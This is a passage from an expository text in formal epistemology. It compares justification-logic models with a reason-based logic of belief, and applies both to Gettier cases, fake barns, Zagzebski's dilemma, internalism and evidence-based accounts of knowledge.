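Besides r:F, "r supports F", and r, "r is an adequate reason", their language has formulas BF, "the agent believes F". (B is now an operator, not the sentence about the Prime Minister's name.) The formula Br therefore means that the agent believes r to be adequate, or, as they also put it, that he accepts r. Two axioms connect the three kinds:

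r:F→(r→F)

r:F→(Br→BF)

The first is the adequacy axiom from earlier. The second is that the agent believes whatever his accepted reasons support. Correspondingly, in a JAM, every term in ℰ is factive, and the agent believes whatever a term in 𝒜 justifies.

Since r is a formula, one reason can support the adequacy of another. In an example from Egré and colleagues, John does a calculation, r, that he does not quite trust, but he would trust his teacher's word, s, that it is correct. Putting r in place of F in the two axioms gives s:r→(s→r) and s:r→(Bs→Br). So if the teacher's word is adequate, so is the calculation, and if John accepts the teacher's word, he also accepts the calculation.

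A reason can count against itself. Suppose a leaflet, r, ends with a warning not to rely on the leaflet, so r:¬r is true. The first axiom gives r→¬r, so the leaflet is not adequate. By the second axiom, a visitor who accepted it would believe both r and ¬r. A further axiom, BF→¬B¬F, rules this out, so she cannot accept the leaflet.

The two frameworks differ as follows.

| | Reason-based belief | JAM |
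|---|---|---|
| The agent relies on a reason | Br, a formula | t is in 𝒜, which no formula expresses |
| The reason is good enough | r, a formula | t is in ℰ, which no formula expresses |
| Belief without any reason | Possible | Impossible |
| Believing both F and ¬F | Impossible | Possible, unless we require 𝒜 to be consistent |
| Belief closed under modus ponens | Not in general | Always |
| A reason for the consequences of F | The same reason that supports F | A compound term |

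The last row reflects a strong assumption. Each reason supports every theorem and everything that follows from what it supports, so a reason behaves like a separate modal box. With the second axiom as it stands, an agent who accepts even one reason believes every logical truth. For this reason, the conference version of the paper replaces the axiom with

B(r:F)→(Br→BF),

under which the agent must also believe that r supports F.

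This only partly solves the problem. Another rule of the logic makes belief in F equivalent to belief in G whenever F and G are provably equivalent. Any two theorems are provably equivalent, so an agent who believes one theorem still believes every theorem.

The conference version also has quantifiers over reasons, so unlike a JAM it can express someone's belief that at least one of her own reasons is bad, written B(∃r)(Br∧¬r). She can have this belief and still accept each of her reasons, because her beliefs need not be closed under conjunction.

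### Internal and external justified true belief

Egré and colleagues use the language to define two notions of justified true belief:

- **Internal:** B(r:F)∧Br∧F. The agent believes that r supports F, accepts r, and F is true.
- **External:** B(r:F)∧Br∧r. The agent believes that r supports F, accepts r, and r is adequate.

The external definition implies that F is true, even though truth is not one of its explicit conditions. This implication requires one more axiom, B(r:F)→(r→r:F), which means that r is adequate only if it actually supports everything the agent believes it supports.

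1. B(r:F) and r. From the external definition.
2. r:F. From 1, by the new axiom.
3. F. From 1 and 2, by r:F→(r→F).

In Gettier's disjunction, let r be Smith's evidence, P "Jones owns a Ford" and Q "Brown is in Barcelona". Smith accepts r and believes both r:P and r:(P→P∨Q). The logic lets him put these together, so he believes r:(P∨Q). Since P∨Q is true, he has an internal justified true belief. If r were adequate, the derivation above would make P true as well. But P is false, so r is not adequate and Smith does not have an external justified true belief. (His belief in r:(P→P∨Q) is belief in a theorem, so he also turns out to believe every other theorem.)

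Egré and colleagues propose that knowledge is external justified true belief, meaning that an agent knows F when the external definition holds for some reason r. As in a JAM, the same reason must be both accepted and good enough.

In a JAM, Smith's evidence t and the compound term c·t are different reasons, so we had to close ℰ under subterms to exclude c·t. Here r itself supports the disjunction, so no extra condition is needed. The 2014 preprint also describes a variant with application, where s·t is a separate reason. No axiom links the adequacy of s·t to that of t, but the other axioms imply a link. Every reason in the variant supports every theorem, so s supports F→F. By application, s·t then supports F whenever t does. If t supports a falsehood, so does s·t, and neither is adequate. In a JAM, c·t need not support every falsehood that t supports, because c may justify only a single axiom.

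### Veridical but inadequate reasons

A reason is veridical if everything it supports is true, which is what "factive" means in a JAM. Every adequate reason is veridical, but not every veridical reason is adequate, so there are three grades:

- **Non-veridical**, such as Smith's evidence about the Ford, which supports a falsehood.
- **Veridical but inadequate**, such as the look of a real barn in a district full of fakes.
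- **Adequate**, such as the look of a barn in an ordinary district.

In a JAM, these are the terms that are not factive, the factive terms outside ℰ, and the terms in ℰ.

Egré and colleagues describe the driver among the fake barns by the formula B(r:P)∧r:P∧Br∧P, where P is "that is a barn". The formula fits a driver in an ordinary district equally well and does not determine whether r is adequate, so we have to add r for one driver and ¬r for the other. They acknowledge that their axioms state only necessary conditions for adequacy and do not include its connection with luck.

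Their semantics does not establish the connection either. Each reason r has its own accessibility relation. The formula r:F is true at a world w when F is true at every world r-accessible from w, and r is adequate at w when w is r-accessible from itself. In a finite model, r can be veridical but inadequate at w only if an exact copy of w is r-accessible from w.

**Proof.** Suppose r is veridical at w, but w is not r-accessible from itself. Some world must be accessible, since otherwise r would support ⊥. Suppose that every accessible world differs from w in the truth value of some formula. For each of these worlds, choose a formula that is true there and false at w. The disjunction of the chosen formulas is true at all accessible worlds, so r supports it, but it is false at w. This contradicts the assumption that r is veridical. So at least one accessible world makes exactly the same formulas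 true as w. ∎

The model therefore distinguishes the two drivers by whether r leads back to the actual world or only to its double, regardless of the fakes down the road.

A reason is adequate or inadequate as a whole, whereas Dretske's conclusive reasons are conclusive only for a particular sentence. The traveller's slow watch is therefore an inadequate reason even for her conclusion that it is not yet four. Egré and colleagues consider judging a reason only by the sentences it supports that are relevant in the context. They accept this as an account of how people ordinarily attribute knowledge, but leave it out of their definition.

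### Good and bad reasons together

People often have several reasons for the same belief, and some may be good while others are bad. Suppose Alice sees Tweedledum in the garden, and a servant tells her, wrongly, that Tweedledee is there too. She concludes from each of these that at least one of the twins is in the garden.

Mersenne primes are primes that are one less than a power of two. A student believes that 2¹³−1, or 8191, is one of them, and she has two justifications, one sound and one unsound. The sound one is that she has divided 8191 by all 24 primes below 90 and found no divisor, which proves that it is prime. The unsound one is her belief that 2ⁿ−1 is prime whenever n is prime, which is false because 2¹¹−1 = 2047 = 23×89.

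By the definitions in a JAM, Alice and the student both have knowledge, because one accepted, knowledge-producing term is enough. Egré and colleagues also think that one adequate reason is enough. They still count it as knowledge when some of a person's reasons are inadequate, but they describe it as confused and lower in quality than the knowledge of someone with the same number of reasons, all adequate.

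Under a stricter rule, an agent would know F only if all his accepted reasons for F were good enough. Given the definitions, this rule cannot simply replace the one in a JAM.

**Theorem.** Suppose ℰ is closed under subterms and the agent accepts a term w that is not in ℰ but justifies some formula G. Then the agent knows nothing under the strict rule.

**Proof.** Let F be anything he believes, and let t be an accepted term that justifies F. Let k be a constant or other ground term that justifies F→(G→F).

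1. [k·t]:(G→F). Application, from k:(F→(G→F)) and t:F.
2. [[k·t]·w]:F. Application, from 1 and w:G.

The terms k, t and w are all in 𝒜, so [k·t]·w is too. It contains w, so it is not in ℰ. The agent therefore has an accepted reason for F that is not good enough, and by the strict rule he does not know F. ∎

If, on the other hand, every accepted term that justifies anything is in ℰ, the agent knows everything he believes. Knowledge would be all or nothing, so a reader with one bad reason for believing a football score would lose her knowledge of geography and even of logic.

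A defender of the strict rule could reply that w is unnecessary in [k·t]·w, because t already supports F without it. The defender could then revise the rule to ignore a term for F if another accepted term for F uses only some of its variables. The argument above then fails, since t has all the variables of [k·t]·w except w. Both of the student's reasons still count, because neither includes the other, so under the revised rule she does not know that 8191 is prime.

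But the revised rule has an odd result for Alice. Let x be what she sees and y what the servant tells her. The only reason that counts for "Tweedledum is in the garden" is x, which is good, so she knows this. For "at least one of the twins is in the garden", two reasons count, a good one built from x and a bad one built from y. She would therefore know that Tweedledum is in the garden without knowing that at least one of the twins is. This is a serious drawback for someone who wants knowledge to be closed under logical consequence, and a good argument for letting one good reason suffice.

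The lenient rule is less convincing if the belief depends little on the good reason. Suppose the student has little confidence in her divisions and would give up her belief about 8191 if she learned about 2047. Acceptance is all or nothing in both frameworks, so neither can represent that her confidence comes mainly from the false rule.

### Is the definition circular?

If "adequate" means "good enough to turn a belief into knowledge", then defining knowledge by adequate reasons is circular. The same objection applies to the term "knowledge-producing". Egré and colleagues concede the point for that reading of "adequate", but suggest that adequacy might be definable without mentioning knowledge, for example by what makes a sentence true. Their other example is formal proof, whose correctness we can check by looking only at the symbols.

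Neither suggestion fully explains what makes a justification good enough for knowledge. The check for formal proofs works only when the reasons are proofs, and nobody doubted which of those were good. The barn makes "that is a barn" true whether or not there are fakes nearby, so an account based on truth-making would need something more to distinguish the driver surrounded by fake barns from the driver who is not.

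A better reply is that the definitions are informative even if adequacy remains unexplained. For example, 𝒜∩ℰ is closed under application for any choice of ℰ, and the result about the strict rule holds for any ℰ closed under subterms. Egré and colleagues take a similar view of their own axioms, which they offer as constraints on adequacy and not as a reduction of it to other concepts.

Some philosophers accept the dependence on knowledge and explain justification in terms of knowledge, rather than the reverse. The simplest such theory in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge-First Theories of Justification* is that a belief is justified exactly when it is knowledge. In a JAM, this would mean that agents could accept only terms in ℰ. Most epistemologists regard it as a serious fault that the theory rules out justified false beliefs and Gettier cases.

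In Alexander Bird's more flexible version, a judgment is justified if someone in the same mental state could have made the corresponding judgment and thereby gained knowledge. We can imitate this with JAMs that are the same in what each term justifies and what the agent accepts, but differ in the facts and in ℰ. A term counts as reasonable if it belongs to ℰ in at least one of these models. Smith's evidence is then reasonable because Jones does own a Ford in one of them.

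However, reasonable terms are not closed under application. The museum's website is in ℰ in some model where the museum opens on Mondays, and the sign on its door is in ℰ in some model where it does not. But the compound term that derives ⊥ from both is never factive, so it is not in ℰ in any model. In a related objection to Bird, Jonathan Ichikawa argues that a person can justifiably infer a conclusion from a justified false belief even if nobody in the same mental state could know that conclusion.

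### Zagzebski's dilemma

In 1994, Linda Zagzebski argued that Gettier cases are inescapable for any account on which a good enough reason can support a falsehood. One can construct such a case by taking a false belief that has a good enough reason and changing the story so that the belief is true because of something unrelated to that reason. For example, someone believes the library is closed because a calendar wrongly marks a holiday, and the library is in fact closed because of a burst pipe. The only way to rule out these cases is to require that good enough reasons never support falsehoods. But then "true" adds nothing to "justified true belief", and perhaps hardly any of our reasons are that good.

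Both frameworks choose this second option. Terms in ℰ are factive, and external justified true belief implies truth without a separate condition. The fear about our reasons is misplaced if their adequacy depends on the circumstances. An accurate calendar can be an adequate reason today even if a misprinted one would have looked the same, and its owner does not have to rule out a misprint. The requirement is therefore much weaker than certainty. Egré and colleagues call their position a weak form of infallibilism, partly because a person who knows something may also have bad reasons for it.

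Requiring a reason to support only truths blocks Zagzebski's recipe for Gettier cases, but it doesn't exclude every lucky belief. The driver among the fake barns has a reason that meets this requirement. Excluding his belief takes a further condition, and Zagzebski's dilemma doesn't show what it should be. She and Williamson conclude that knowledge cannot be defined as belief plus other conditions. Egré and colleagues define it that way, but they can still accept this conclusion because they leave adequacy unanalysed.

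### Must the agent have access to the quality of a reason?

Internalists about justification hold that whether a person's belief is justified depends only on what is internal to that person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* distinguishes two versions of this view. Accessibilists define the internal as what a person can discover by reflection, and mentalists define it as the person's mental life. Externalists deny that internal factors alone determine whether a belief is justified.

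A JAM can accommodate both. An agent's beliefs depend on 𝒜 and on which formulas each term justifies, while his knowledge also depends on ℰ, which can change without any change in him. If Jones had owned the Ford, Smith could have had knowledge with the same reasons and beliefs. An internalist who wants to call Smith equally justified in both cases can use "justified" for belief based on accepted reasons, and use ℰ only in the account of knowledge.

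Laurence BonJour argues that reliability alone is not enough for knowledge. In his example, Norman is a completely reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence for or against his having this power. One day his clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York City. BonJour holds that this belief is not justified and is therefore not knowledge.

On the reason-based account of belief, Norman lacks knowledge, which is BonJour's verdict. Even if Norman's clairvoyance is an adequate reason r, he has no idea that he is clairvoyant, so he does not believe that r supports anything, and B(r:F) is false. The definition of a JAM, however, does not require agents to have beliefs about the terms they accept. If "accepting" a reason can mean simply being moved by it, we may put Norman's clairvoyance in both 𝒜 and ℰ, and he then knows where the President is.

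Amia Srinivasan's dinner-party example favours the looser notion of acceptance. Nour, a British woman of Arab descent, leaves dinner at a friend's house convinced that her host is racist, although she cannot identify anything he did that showed it. He is racist, and she has unconsciously registered subtle cues. Srinivasan thinks that Nour knows he is racist. But if Nour has no beliefs about those cues, Egré and colleagues' definition excludes her along with Norman. A JAM can count the cues as accepted and treat Norman differently, but it does not explain the difference.

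An internalist may ask for more than a belief that the reason is adequate. Suppose John's teacher tells all the pupils that their work is correct. John trusts his calculation only because of this worthless assurance, but the calculation happens to be flawless. He believes that it supports the answer, he accepts it, and it is adequate, so he knows the answer under the definition, regardless of why he accepts the calculation.

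We could require John to know that his calculation is adequate. We can express this in the language as the requirement that there be an accepted, adequate reason s that he believes supports r. This excludes the worthless assurance, but if the demand applies to every reason, he also needs an adequate reason to trust s, and so on. A reason that supports its own adequacy, s:s, would end the regress, but a teacher doesn't become more trustworthy by vouching for himself. Unless we accept an infinite series of reasons, some reason must give knowledge without a further reason supporting it, which is an externalist conclusion, at least about that reason.

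### Evidence that survives objections

Another research programme tries to explain more fully what makes evidence good. In *The Logic of Justified Belief, Explicit Knowledge, and Conclusive Evidence* (2014), Alexandru Baltag, Bryan Renne and Sonja Smets developed a logic of completely trustworthy, or "conclusive", evidence. They treat availability, admissibility and goodness as separate properties of evidence. Roughly, availability corresponds to 𝒜, admissibility to t:F, and goodness to ℰ. They modify Fitting's semantics to exclude Gettier cases from the start.

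Baltag, Fiutek and Smets's logic adds terms for evidence to plausibility models, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Appendix K* explains. These models order the possible worlds by how plausible the agent finds them, so they also represent what the agent would believe after learning something new. This order, which a JAM lacks, lets us ask whether a belief would survive the discovery of further truths, an idea familiar from defeasibility theories of knowledge. Baltag, Fiutek and Smets take their inspiration from one such theory, Keith Lehrer's account of knowledge as "undefeated justified acceptance".

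Baltag, Bezhanishvili and colleagues, in *Justified Belief, Knowledge, and the Topology of Evidence*, define precisely what it means for a justification to survive objections, without using justification terms. They treat a piece of evidence as the set of worlds where it is true. The agent can combine pieces by taking the worlds they have in common. An argument is a union of such combinations, and it supports P if P is true at all its worlds. The agent is justified in believing P if some argument for P is consistent with every consistent piece or combination of pieces of evidence. The agent knows P if such an argument is also true at the actual world.

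Russell's example shows how this works, with the same three worlds as in the modal model: Bannerman (the actual world), Balfour and Gladstone.

- If the only evidence is that it was Balfour, nothing contradicts it. The man is justified in believing that the name began with a B. But the argument is false at the actual world, so he does not know it.
- Suppose there is also evidence that it was Bannerman. Each piece now contradicts the other, so he is not justified in believing either name. Their union, "Balfour or Bannerman", is consistent with both pieces and true, and it supports the conclusion that the name began with a B. So he knows that.

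The second result is right for someone who has weighed both pieces of evidence, but not for Russell's man, who ignores the good evidence for Bannerman. To get the right answer for him, we have to delete that evidence, and then the model no longer shows that he had a good reason available. Artemov found the same fault in the modal description.

The test doesn't help with the fake barns either. No evidence contradicts the claim that this object is a barn, and the claim is true, so by this test the driver knows it. The test also allows a single misleading notice to destroy knowledge. If the museum's website is right and the sign on its door is wrong, each is evidence against the other, so neither gives the visitor knowledge, whichever one the visitor trusts.

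### Knowledge on a budget

Renne asked in 2013 how to compare the quality of justifications for a given purpose and context. A JAM cannot rank them, because each justification is either in ℰ or not. *Knowledge on a Budget* (Majer, Manoorkar and colleagues, 2026) grades knowledge itself by the resources used to obtain evidence. It keeps the sets of worlds but adds a record of which resources, such as time, money or security clearance, are sufficient to obtain each piece of evidence.

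Majer and colleagues define knowledge using two budgets. A person knows P, given budgets a and b, if an argument for P is obtainable within a, is true, and is consistent with all the consistent evidence obtainable within b. The first budget covers finding support for P, and the second covers finding objections. Dropping the requirement that the argument be true gives justified belief. If both budgets are small, a claim needs only easily obtained evidence that no other easily obtained evidence contradicts. They call this superficial justification and mention the spread of unsubstantiated claims on social networks as an example.

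Suppose that remembering Balfour takes Russell's man 1 unit of effort, and looking up Bannerman in an almanac takes 5. If he has 1 unit for finding support and 1 for finding objections, he is justified in believing that the late Prime Minister was Balfour, but if he has 5 for objections he is not, because he can then consult the almanac. We can describe his mistake as a failure to look far enough for objections, which a JAM does not represent.

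The framework gives a less satisfactory answer to whether he knows that the name began with a B. Resources that are enough for a piece of evidence are also enough for anything weaker, so the memory of Balfour makes the weaker argument "Balfour or Bannerman" available with 1 unit of resources. That argument is true and consistent with all the evidence, so he counts as knowing that the name began with a B without opening the almanac.

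This happens because of a general feature of the framework, which Majer and colleagues prove. Truthful evidence for P is obtainable within a budget exactly when some evidence for P is obtainable within that budget and truthful evidence for P exists, whatever budget it requires. Different pieces of evidence can satisfy these two conditions, just as w and r separately made JB and EB true in the JAM for Russell's example.

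We can avoid the wrong verdict by allowing only arguments built from evidence the man can afford. With 1 unit he has only the memory of Balfour, which is false, so he does not know the letter. But if he can afford the almanac and never opens it, the model again counts him as knowing, because it represents what he can afford and not what he relies on. The model therefore needs a counterpart of 𝒜 even when the evidence has prices.
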